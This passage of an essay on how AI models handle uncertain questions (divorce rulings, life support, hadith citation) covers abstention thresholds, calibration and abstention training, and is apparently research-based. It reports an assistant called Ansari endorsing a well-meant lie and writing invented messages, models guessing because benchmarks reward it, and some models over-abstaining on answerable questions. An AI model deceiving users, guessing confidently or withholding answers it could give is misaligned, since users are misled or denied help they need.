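The one-page guide that Kadous and Olsen gave the models in JaleesBench is closer to a mufti's manual, but it conflicts with al-Nawawi on how to answer disputed questions. Under the guide, a model must never issue a definitive ruling on a matter that scholars genuinely dispute. It should acknowledge the disagreement and refer the user to a qualified scholar who can hear the full circumstances. Al-Nawawi let a mufti send a questioner elsewhere, but he expected a mufti who knew the preferred view to state it.

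In practice the two are closer than they look, because the guide also requires real help with the practical matter, with "a real plan" rather than "vague piety". A model that followed all of it couldn't stop at "opinions differ" either. The guide raised scores, but those gains are no evidence for the ban on rulings, because the benchmark avoided live scholarly disputes. Kadous and Olsen drew their scenarios from another of al-Nawawi's books, a collection of Quranic verses and hadith on virtues and vices, partly to avoid those disputes.

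### What readers take from a hedge

Holm, in *Ethical AI in Islamic Studies*, asked four AI systems whether Islamic law permits non-Muslims in a Muslim-majority country to drink alcohol. Mistral's Le Chat answered that it depends on national law, and she gave it 0 out of 3. The reply didn't address Islamic law, which she had asked about. It also named a condition but gave no verdict for any version of it, so it wasn't a conditional answer. Usul.ai, which searches a library of Islamic texts, scored highest, with 2 out of 3. It answered that non-Muslims generally may not drink but can do so in private.

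Holm also found that ChatGPT's apologetic, conciliatory tone made its replies less clear. She asked only three questions and marked the replies alone, so her test illustrates these problems but doesn't measure how common they are.

Replacing vague words with numbers may not help much. *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) cites Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that people reason better with qualitative cues or natural frequencies than with abstract percentages. A wife who reads that there is a 70% chance she is still married can't tell what the figure measures. If she reads "About seven in ten of these scholars would say so", she at least knows what is being counted, but the model needs some basis for the number.

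Atf and Lewis propose dropping numerical scores in favour of a fixed rule:

| Uncertainty | Form of reply |
|---|---|
| High | A warning and a referral to an expert |
| Medium | A partial answer with an authoritative reference |
| Low | A full answer with a disclaimer |

Anyone can inspect or edit such a rule, which is an advantage. But the level of uncertainty isn't enough to choose the form of a reply. A system that was highly uncertain whether the wife is married would warn her and refer her elsewhere, even if it could give a firm ruling for each thing her husband might have meant. One of the paper's examples goes wrong in a similar way. A user asks whether Canada's new climate act alone will keep global warming below 1.5°C over the next decade, and the system replies that there is too little evidence and refers the user to the climate literature. The answer is no, because Canada produces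 less than 2% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

The rule also adds a disclaimer to the most confident answers. Readers who see a disclaimer on every answer will probably stop noticing it, even when it matters. Atf and Lewis tested their rules on simulated scenarios, which can't show how people with a decision to make would respond. Al-Nawawi, by contrast, let a mufti strengthen an answer when the situation called for it, with phrases such as "this is the consensus of the Muslims". A questioner who sometimes sees that phrase can take its absence as a sign that an answer may be less settled.

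A hedge is more useful if the adviser explains why it is tentative. An adviser might say, "I lean towards this, mainly because of what your father told you, and I would change my mind if the doctors expected him to recover." This commits the adviser to a view and shows the son what to check, unlike "There are strong arguments on both sides."

### The deterrent answer

In one kind of case, the manual lets a mufti answer more severely than he believes. When a man asked Ibn 'Abbas whether a murderer can repent, he said no, but he said yes to another man who asked the same question. He explained that he saw "a desire to kill" in the first man's eyes and wanted to stop him, while the second had already killed and came in submission, so he didn't want to drive him to despair.

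Al-Saymari concluded from this that a mufti may give a harsh answer to deter a layperson, even if he doesn't believe its apparent meaning, as long as the words can bear another interpretation. For example, if a man asks whether he would face retaliation for killing his slave, the mufti may quote a report that Muhammad said "We will kill whoever kills his slave".

The mufti's answer deters only if the questioner misses the second interpretation, so the mufti is relying on a false belief even if that interpretation saves him from lying outright. Mowshowitz's list of rules in the February 2025 Model Spec includes "Do not lie", and the October 2026 version requires the model to be truthful about what it knows. A narrow ban on lying might allow an answer that is defensible in some sense, but the broader requirement seems to rule it out. A model shouldn't tell a user that a murderer can't repent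 if it believes otherwise.

Few people would blame Ibn 'Abbas if his answer prevented a murder, and anyone who defends an honesty rule with no exceptions has to accept that someone may sometimes die because of it. But a model is in a worse position to use the exception, because Ibn 'Abbas could look at the man and a model may have only the typed words. It may mistake remorse for intent, and then it would push a repentant person towards the despair that Ibn 'Abbas was careful to avoid. Users also compare replies, and once they know that a model exaggerates to frighten people, they have reason to discount its stern answers, even the true ones.

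Permission to mislead for a good end is also easy to apply too broadly. In one JaleesBench scenario, a user wants to reconcile two estranged brothers by telling each that the other has said affectionate things, though neither has. Ansari found a real dispensation that allows a well-meant lie to make peace, told the user that the plan was highly praised, and wrote the invented messages. The two judging models, which work from the same texts and scoring rules, gave its replies the lowest mark under every kind of pushback. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model that Ansari is built on, refused when given the one-page guide and wrote truthful messages instead.

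An honest model can still treat the two men differently. With the first, it can decline to discuss repentance, tell him plainly not to kill anyone and urge him to get away from the person he is angry with. With the second, it can answer the question. Kadous and Olsen's guide allows such tailoring because the despairing need hope and the complacent need fear, but it calls softening the truth "betrayal". Making the truth sound harsher should count as betrayal too. Otherwise a model could tell a hot-tempered husband that his three messages had certainly ended his marriage, to scare him out of doing it again, and his wife would have to bear the consequences.

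### The divorce message

Suppose the wife writes only that her husband sent her "you are divorced" three times in anger, and asks whether they are still married. The model could reply in any of these ways.

| Form | Possible reply | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Yes, you are still married." | Too soon, because the model doesn't know what he intended or which school they follow |
| Request for facts | "What has he said about why he wrote it? Whose rulings do you both follow?" | The best opening, if she can answer |
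| Conditional answer | "If he didn't intend a divorce, Islamweb's scholars would say the marriage stands. If he did, they count one divorce, unless he specifically intended three. A Hanafi office in Birmingham would generally count three." | The best reply if she can't answer, or follows no school |
| Partial answer | "I can't yet tell you how many divorces this is. If it is one, he has about three menstrual cycles to take you back." | Useful, because the deadline may already be running |
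| Hedge | "Many scholars would say that you are still married, though opinions differ." | Perhaps true, but it reassures her without telling her what to do |
| Silence | "I can't advise on religious matters." | Leaves her with the deadline and no warning of it |

The model should first ask what her husband has said, and then explain why it matters. If it opens with the conditional answer, she learns which account of his intention would save the marriage, and he may well give that account whether or not it is true. In the case from April 2026, the husband said only afterwards that he hadn't meant it. The model should also keep to the two questions, because someone who has to decide where to sleep tonight won't get through ten.

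The model can then combine forms of answer. After setting out the conditional answer and the deadline, it can suggest that the couple sleep apart until a scholar has heard from the husband. This avoids what they would regard as sin, however many divorces the messages amounted to, and is a small burden if the marriage turns out to be intact.

She may push back with "Please, I just need you to tell me we're still married", the kind of pressure that models handled worst in JaleesBench. On average, all eight systems gave worse advice after pushback, and their advice worsened most when users insisted or made a personal appeal. Kadous and Olsen then added an instruction telling Ansari to change how it speaks but never what it counsels, and its score after pushback rose from 0.48 to 0.84.

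A conditional answer should be fairly easy to maintain under this pressure, because the model can repeat the same rulings more gently. The model should revise its answer if she gives it a new fact, such as an earlier message in which her husband threatened to divorce her, but not just because she pleads.

### Whether to end a father's life support

A son writes that his father is on a ventilator and the doctors don't expect him to wake. The son thinks they should let his father go, but his sister wants treatment to continue. He asks whether he should tell the doctors to stop.

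Answering "Yes, let him go" would be reckless. With the illustrative harms used earlier, the model would need to be more than 96% sure before it advised stopping, and a few sentences from one side of a family dispute don't seem enough to justify that confidence. "No, keep going" needs less certainty, but the model would have no better reason for that answer than caution.

The model should again start by asking for facts. It needs to know whether the father ever said or wrote what he would want, whether he appointed someone to decide for him, and where he is being treated. It should also ask why the sister objects. She may doubt the doctors' prognosis, remember a conversation that her brother wasn't part of, or believe that ending treatment is a sin. A second medical opinion might settle her doubts about the prognosis but wouldn't resolve a religious objection. If the son doesn't know her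 reason, he will realize from the question that he needs to ask her.

The model can then give a fairly specific conditional answer. If the father clearly said he wouldn't want to live like this, and the doctors are confident he won't recover, the model can say that stopping treatment would respect his wishes and that his daughter's grief deserves patience but doesn't outweigh them. If the father asked for everything possible to be done, the son's own view doesn't outweigh that request either.

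Both rulings assume that the father's own wishes should decide the matter. The Lawfare essay describes Anthropic's constitution as centred on the autonomous individual and recognisably Western, and a model trained on it may apply this assumption without mentioning it. In a family that believes life is not theirs to end, the sister may reject the assumption. The model should therefore state it, as in "if you both accept that this was his decision to make", so that the son can see what he and his sister disagree about.

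The conditional answer doesn't settle the question if nobody knows what the father wanted. More facts may not help then, and competent advisers would disagree. A hedge is then the honest answer, as long as the model gives its reasons. It could write that it leans towards stopping because the doctors see no prospect of recovery, that this is its own judgement and thoughtful people would disagree, and that a sign of improvement would change its answer. Al-Nawawi might not count this as a proper fatwa, but the son can test it against what he knows of his father.

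A partial answer is useful at any stage, because the son is asking both who may decide and what they should decide. In many places, a written directive or an appointed representative takes priority over the other relatives, so the son may not have the authority he assumes. The model can tell him to ask the hospital who the legal decision-maker is and whether it has an ethics service that could meet with both siblings. He can ask today, even if he is still unsure about the rest.

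He might also ask for the arguments most likely to get his sister overruled. Al-Nawawi warns a mufti against writing down only what favours the questioner, and against coaching one party to a dispute in how to make a claim. The mufti may ask what the person is claiming, then point out what supports or undermines the claim. That is a good rule for the model too, since the sister may be putting the same question to another chatbot.

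Silence favors the sister. If the model declines to answer and the son does nothing, the father stays on the ventilator, as she wants. If the doctors can wait a week, the delay may do little harm, and the family can use the time to talk. If the father is in pain, the delay makes him suffer longer.

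## Measuring confidence and setting a threshold

A conditional answer is reliable only if the rulings in it are correct. Before a model tells the wife that a Hanafi office would count three divorces, it needs some measure of how likely that statement is to be correct. This probability is p in the cost rule. Nobody can observe p directly, so developers use a score in its place and check the score on questions whose answers they know.

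### A predictor and a selection function

Ruggieri and Pugnana write selective prediction as a pair of functions: a predictor f, which gives an answer f(x) to every question x, and a selection function g, which usually compares a confidence score c(x) with a threshold τ:

g(x) = 1 (release the answer) if c(x) > τ, and 0 (abstain) otherwise.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then

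coverage = average of g(x)

selective risk = average of [loss × g(x)] ÷ coverage.

Suppose a model answers ten questions about divorce law and gets three wrong. Raising the threshold might have these effects:

| Threshold τ | Answers released | Wrong answers released | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.82 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
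| 0.87 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% |

Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. Risk drops quickly as coverage shrinks if the confidence score is good, but the curve is roughly flat if the score is useless, because the system discards right and wrong answers alike. Risk doesn't always fall as the threshold rises. In this example, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.82 increases the risk because the two additional answers the system withholds were both right.

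The 0% in the last row rests on four answers, so it means very little. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) shows that with n released answers, the chance that the observed error rate is off by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). With 200 answers, the chance of being off by more than ten percentage points is therefore at most about 4%. With 20 answers, the limit is above 1, so it is uninformative.

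### Where the score comes from

When a model has to pick from fixed options, a developer can read a score from its output. The model assigns a number z to each option, and a formula called softmax turns these into probabilities:

probability of option i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ sum over all options j of exp(z_j / T).

The score is the probability of the chosen option. T, the temperature, is normally 1, and the resulting probabilities are often too high. A developer can correct this by choosing the T that makes them match how often the model is right on a separate set of questions. Suppose z is 4 for "still married" and 0 for "divorced". The score for "still married" is 98% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 4. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, needed a T of 4.1 for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When each question has two options,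 changing T doesn't affect how answers to different questions rank by score, so the correction makes the scores more accurate but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Option probabilities are less useful for free-form replies because probability is split between replies that mean the same thing, such as "You are still married" and "the marriage stands".

A developer can also ask the model how sure it is, which works for any kind of reply. Kumaran and colleagues showed four models their own earlier answers and had them choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than its option probabilities did.

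Another approach is to ask the same question several times and compare the replies. This fails when a model repeats the same mistake every time, so Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, bring in other models. They give each pair of replies a similarity, close to 1 if the two mean the same, and calculate:

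own uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among the model's own replies

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the model's replies and other models' replies

cross-model uncertainty = total − own.

Suppose the model tells the wife in all ten replies that the messages count as one divorce. Its own uncertainty is 0. If half of the other models' replies say three divorces, and a contradictory reply has a similarity of 0, total uncertainty is 0.5, all of it from disagreement with the other models. Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. When a model answered consistently, the other models disagreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones. Two replies from each of five models generally revealed errors better than ten replies from one model.

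Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, found a cheaper version. The second model writes nothing. It reads the first model's answer, and the developer calculates how improbable it found each word, on average:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(word)).

If the second model gave every word a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and at 0.1 it is 10. Gorbett and Jana measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a worse score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, AUROC averaged 0.73 for the second model's perplexity and 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model had to differ from the first but didn't have to be stronger on this exam. On some trivia questions, though, the first model's own scores did better.

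### Whether models use their own confidence

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models use confidence when deciding whether to abstain. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and it answered 63.7% correctly. Then they added an option to abstain and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, a gain of about five percentage points.

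The model's confidence in the first round was the best predictor of which questions it would abstain on, with roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty or wording. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They recorded its activity on questions where it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining, and subtracted its activity on questions where the preference was weak. They then added the difference to the model's activity while it worked on 500 new questions. Without any change, the model abstained on 28.2% of these questions. Adding the difference at the strongest setting lowered the rate to 7.0%, while subtracting it instead raised the rate to 66.5%.

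This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but somewhat weaker evidence that it is confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues chose the questions by comparing the best answer with the option to abstain, so the pattern they added may include an inclination to answer that is separate from confidence. The model's confidence also differs from an ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma's internal activity just before it answered predicted correctness only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59.

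They also told the models to answer only if they were more than a given percentage sure. GPT-4o was far too cautious. It abstained half the time when it was 80% confident, even when told to answer if it was more than about 46% sure. The same wording had little effect on Gemma, which needed a different prompt. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a developer who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" into a prompt shouldn't assume the model will apply a 90% threshold. A separate rule that compares a measured score with τ avoids this problem.

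### How a threshold gets a guarantee

A developer could choose the threshold that gave a 5% error rate in a test, but a low error rate on a few dozen questions may be luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a procedure that allows for luck:

1. Collect calibration questions with known answers, and record the model's score on each one and whether it was right.
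2. Fix a list of K candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
3. For each candidate, count the n answers it would release and the k errors among them, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. Choose the candidate that releases the most answers while its bound stays within the target error rate. If no candidate passes, the target is unattainable with this model and score.

One way to calculate the bound is the Clopper–Pearson method. It finds the error rate u at which a result this good, with k errors or fewer, would have only a small probability γ:

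sum from i = 0 to k of C(n, i) × u^i × (1 − u)^(n − i) = γ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers from n. Suppose a threshold releases 50 answers and two are wrong. The observed error rate is 4%, but with γ = 0.05 the bound is 12%. If the same 4% came from 500 answers, the bound would be just under 6%.

Trying many thresholds also makes it more likely that one will look safe by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the risk of a threshold picked this way as a separate statistical question from how well the score works. The simplest correction, the union bound, divides the permitted chance of failure δ equally among the K candidates, so that γ = δ/K. With ten candidates and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the error rate for two errors in 50 rises from 12% to 17%.

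Dong and Shinnou tested Qwen2.5-14B on a set of common-sense questions, and it got 17% wrong when it answered all of them. With a target error rate of 5% it answered 66% of them, and with a target of 10% it answered 87%. For a weaker model, Vicuna-13B, usually no threshold could meet the 5% target. They split the data at random 100 times, and no threshold passed in 86 of the splits. In the other 14, the error rate on new questions averaged 5.5%, slightly above the target, probably in part because their experiments left out the division by K. Thresholds that pass are also more likely to have passed by luck when the target is barely attainable.

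### Misquoted verses and hadith

Scripture suits this method because the Qur'an and the main hadith collections have fixed texts. In *IslamicEval 2025*, Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) had six models answer religious questions with quotations from both, and experts checked every quotation. ALLaM-7B, an Arabic-focused model, quoted 84% of its Qur'anic verses correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B quoted less than 5% correctly. One task in the competition required teams to replace each misquotation with the exact authentic text or report that none existed. The best team was right 68.18% of the time, compared with the 67.52% a team would have scored by reporting that no authentic text existed for any of them.

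The competition gave teams no way to abstain, so Rushdi, Khan and Akengin added one in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*. They gathered seven model outputs for each misquotation, some already public and some from their own runs of models from different families. The score was the share of outputs that disagreed with the majority, so if five of the seven gave the same correction, it would be 2/7. They set the threshold using a 60/40 calibration split and a Clopper–Pearson bound with the union-bound correction. On the development set, the system beat the leaderboard's reference score once it abstained on 14% of the quotations. When it abstained on 44%, it was correct on about 94% of the rest, and the bound certified thresholds near that abstention rate.

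In selective prediction terms, that is 56% coverage and an observed selective risk of 6%. The guaranteed error rate must be higher than 6%, possibly much higher, because the development set had only 50 annotated answers for this part of the task, though an answer could contain several quotations. If the 94% had come from 47 correct results out of 50, the Clopper–Pearson bound at γ = 0.05 would be nearly 15% even before the union-bound correction.

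A high score on this task also doesn't necessarily mean the system can restore a misquoted verse. About two thirds of the misquotations in the test set had no valid correction, so a system could do well by mostly answering "no such text exists" and abstaining on the rest. That would still be useful to someone who has received a doubtful hadith about divorce. But for a model that is about to quote scripture itself, looking up the text is a better safeguard. Mubarak and colleagues also recommend preventing errors this way rather than correcting them afterwards.

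### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that future questions come from the same mix as the calibration questions, and that the model and its settings stay the same. Neither assumption is likely to hold for long in a public chatbot. A threshold calibrated on clearly written exam questions about divorce may fail on a message that starts partway through a quarrel, and a model update makes the old calibration unreliable. Even when both assumptions hold, a misleading calibration sample can make the threshold too lenient, with probability up to δ.

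The guarantee also covers only the average error rate. Suppose a system releases 80 answers about prayer, each 99% likely to be right, and 20 about divorce, each 60% likely to be right. On average, 8.8 of the 100 answers will be wrong, which meets a 10% target even though about eight of the 20 divorce answers will be wrong. If a wrong answer were ten times as bad as a withheld one, the cost rule would withhold all 20 divorce answers, because it applies to each question separately.

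A developer can set a separate threshold for each kind of question. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) belongs to a line of work on controlling risk by group. But each group needs its own calibration data. Certifying a 5% error rate at γ = 0.05 takes at least 59 released answers with no mistakes. For three topics in each of four schools, specialists would have to check at least 708 answers, and considerably more if the model makes any mistakes.

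### When the right answer is not on the list

A model that looks up its sources can still fail if the source it needs is missing. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this with 5,314 passages from CaseHOLD, a larger collection from US court opinions. In each passage, a court cites an earlier case and summarises its holding, the point of law that the case decided. CaseHOLD removes the summary and offers five holdings to choose from. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of the passages replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so that the sixth option was correct.

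Six of the ten models were ordinary generative models. The other four were decision models, a type that became popular after the company TypeSafe released one called Jev in September 2026. Decision models are built on language models, but they return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows seven of the ten models.

| Model | Type | Correct on the original test (%) | Chose a holding when none was right (%) | Abstained when one was right (%) |
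|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 78.3 | 30.1 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.2 | 37.8 | 4.2 |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9 | 41.0 | 9.5 |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 88.1 | 56.5 | 1.8 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 74.6 | 61.6 | 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75.2 | 81.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 67.4 | 85.6 | 2.1 |

When no holding was correct, the generative models still chose one in 38% to 86% of cases. Jev did so in 30%, the lowest share of any model, but it also abstained on 26% of the passages that had a correct holding. Pplx-decider matched Gemini on the original test at about 1/55 of the cost, but it was much more likely to choose a holding when none was correct. High accuracy on a test that always includes the answer therefore does not reliably predict what a model does when the answer is missing.

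A user can adjust a decision model by choosing how high its probability of "none of these" must be before it abstains. This helps, but Gemini still did better than any of the four decision models could when set to match Gemini's rate of false abstention. In a pilot, Demir also asked GPT-6 Luna, a generative model, to state its confidence. When none of the holdings was right, its stated confidence in the one it chose averaged 91%. Discarding every choice below 90% still removed many of its mistakes, so its stated confidence was far too high but partly separated good answers from bad.

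The models had learned much of the case law in training. Gemini picked the right holding 74% of the time from only the cited case's name and reference. But replacing the names and references in the passages with invented ones lowered the models' accuracy by at most 5.7 points, so they weren't relying mainly on memory. The test covers only one kind of gap. For example, "none of these" doesn't capture a lawyer's reliance on a case that a later court has overruled.

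### Combining two models

Demir tried three ways of combining a decision model with a generative one. Under the veto policy, the generative model's answer stands unless the decision model's probability of "none of these" exceeds a threshold. Under the agreement gate, an answer stands only if both models choose it; otherwise, a person reviews the passage. The third method reduces calls to the generative model by using it only when the decision model isn't confident enough to answer.

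The agreement gate between Gemini and pplx-decider cut wrong citations from 18.4% of passages to 9.4%. Unnecessary reviews, in which a person checks a passage even though the correct holding was there, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The real workload is larger because a person must also review passages without a correct holding, and Demir counts flagging those as a success. Based on the published figures, at least a third of all passages would go to a person.

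Whether that is worthwhile depends on k, the number of unnecessary reviews that one wrong citation is worth. Demir scores each policy as

cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews.

The published percentages allow a comparison of the individual models. In the version with missing holdings, Gemini got 21.6% of the 5,314 passages wrong, or about 1,148. Of these, 153 were false abstentions, which leaves 995 wrong citations. The same calculation for Jev gives 955 false abstentions and 964 wrong citations. If a wrong citation counts k times as much as a false abstention, the weighted error total is 995k + 153 for Gemini and 964k + 955 for Jev. Jev's total is lower only when k is above about 26. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true threshold could be anywhere from about 20 to 36. The difference of 31 wrong citations is also small enough to be due to chance.

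Jev's caution helps little overall because Jev is less accurate when the right holding is present. It makes about 129 fewer wrong citations than Gemini when no holding is right, but about 97 more when one is.

| Cost per 100 passages | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pplx-decider | 27 | 130 | 258 | 1,285 |
| D1-ultra | 26 | 106 | 205 | 1,001 |
| Jev | 36 | 109 | 199 | 925 |
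| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22 | 96 | 190 | 939 |
| Gemini and pplx-decider, agreement gate | 22 | 60 | 107 | 483 |

The last row comes from the 70% of passages that Demir set aside for testing the policies. The table leaves out the price of running the models, which was under a dollar per thousand questions for each model. The gate does better than Gemini alone once a wrong citation counts as slightly worse than one unnecessary review, and it beats Jev at every value of k because it makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the passages to review and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less.

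Demir knows of no measurement of k for legal research, and k would vary with the user. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, so k is high and many reviews are worthwhile. A wife with no scholar to ask loses much more when the model abstains, so her k is lower and the gate helps her less.

### High confidence on a contested question

All of these studies count an answer as right if it matches a reference, such as the authentic text of a verse or the court's written holding. There is such a reference for what the Hanafi school holds and for who may legally decide for the son's father, but there may not be one for the son's main question, whether to stop treatment.

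A model could still be very confident about it. If it were trained on texts that mostly favour stopping treatment in such cases, it might give that answer every time with high probability. Other models trained on much the same texts would agree, so cross-model disagreement would be low too. Hamidieh and colleagues found their cross-model signal most informative on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions and translation. In the kidney study, models often went against the majority precisely where people were divided.

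Calibration can't correct this, because it requires questions with known right answers. If a developer treats the majority opinion of a group of raters as the right answer, a certified error rate of 5% means only that the model will rarely contradict that majority.

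## Training a model to abstain

A threshold can hold back a bad answer after the model has produced it. Developers can also train the model to say "I don't know", but first they have to undo a tendency to guess that comes from the rest of its training.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that such answers persist because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

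Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model can reliably answer 60 of them and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses on those 40, its expected score is 70 points, with 30 mistakes. If it answers "I don't know" to them, it makes no mistakes but gets only 60 points, so it ranks lower. Subtracting a point for each mistake reverses the order, because guessing now has an expected score of 40 points and abstaining still gets 60.

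Kalai and colleagues prove that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, abstaining is never the best reply, however uncertain the model is. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so their choices favour guessing even if nobody intends it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, gives an example from a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

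Grading explains why models keep guessing, but the guessing begins earlier, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. A model may have similar trouble with the conditions that one eleventh-century manual sets for a sale, since few other texts repeat them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can still avoid false answers by abstaining when it is uncertain.

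Ordinary benchmarks encourage models to guess because they set λ, the penalty for a wrong answer in the exam scoring used earlier, at zero. A mufti had the opposite incentive, since he feared God's judgement for a wrong fatwa and gained nothing from a lucky guess. A mufti like Malik was reluctant to answer, as if λ were very high. The jurists countered this reluctance with a duty to answer, and developers can counter models' bias toward guessing by penalizing errors.

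### Stating the penalty in the prompt

The easiest remedy would be to tell the model the penalty for a mistake. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tried this with 11 models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. They told the models in the prompt that a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

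The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. No model abstained on any of the 1,273 medical questions at any penalty. The clearest exception was GPT-4o, whose abstention rate on the science questions rose from about 5% with no penalty to 21% at a penalty of 100.

Newer models respond better to a stated scoring rule, but they still answer too often. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 more than 4,000 factual questions and stated the scoring rule in the prompt. All four abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. When a wrong answer lost as many points as a right answer gained, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. But when a wrong answer lost three or nine times as many, every model scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every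 question.

### Rewards and penalties in training

Early attempts to train abstention used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written examples. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, R-Tuning, which based its examples on what the model appeared to know. In the simplest version, the developer asks the model questions with known answers and trains it to express uncertainty on those it got wrong. One weakness is that the examples reflect the model as it was before training. Another is that they don't indicate how bad a mistake is.

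Reinforcement learning can include that cost. Mohamadi and colleagues changed the usual training for reasoning models in one respect, the reward:

1. The model writes eight replies to a question, with permission to say "I don't know".
2. A program gives each reply 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. (A reply in the wrong format loses λ/2.)
3. Training makes replies that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

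Suppose the eight replies include two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. With λ = 1, the average reward is −0.25, so training encourages the abstentions as well as the right answers. With λ = 0, the average is 0.25, so training discourages abstaining. A model trained for thousands of such steps with no penalty for errors learns never to abstain.

Mohamadi and colleagues first used logic puzzles in which the model has to work out which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 80,000 puzzles with different penalties. The copy trained without a penalty almost never abstained and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of λ = 1, the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and wrong answers fell below 2%.

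Length may partly explain why the model appears to have a good sense of its own limits. At the start of training, about 90% of its attempts at hard puzzles ran past the length limit, and it was instructed to say "I don't know" if it couldn't finish in time. It may therefore have abstained on some puzzles because its attempts were too long rather than because it was too uncertain.

They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics:

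| Penalty λ | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | Correct among answers given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5 | 0.1 | 11.4 | 88.6 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 93.4 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 94.0 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 34.4 | 2.8 | 95.8 |

Raising the penalty λ from 0 to 1 nearly halves the errors and loses less than one percentage point of correct answers. Raising it from 5 to 10 loses almost eight correct answers for every error it prevents, which is worthwhile only if a mistake is that much worse than a withheld answer.

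An adviser also needs to abstain more readily when a mistake would do more harm. A mistake about a divorce, for example, does more harm than one about a missed prayer. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one model to do this by varying the penalty for wrong answers from question to question and stating it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 for the separately trained models.

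They also combined the separate models, asking the most cautious one first and moving to the next whenever one abstained. With all five models, 90.0% of the final answers were correct and 10.0% were wrong, nearly as many as with the model trained without a penalty. When they left that model out, errors fell to 6.9%, but the model trained with λ = 1 did about as well alone.

### When a model learns to abstain on everything

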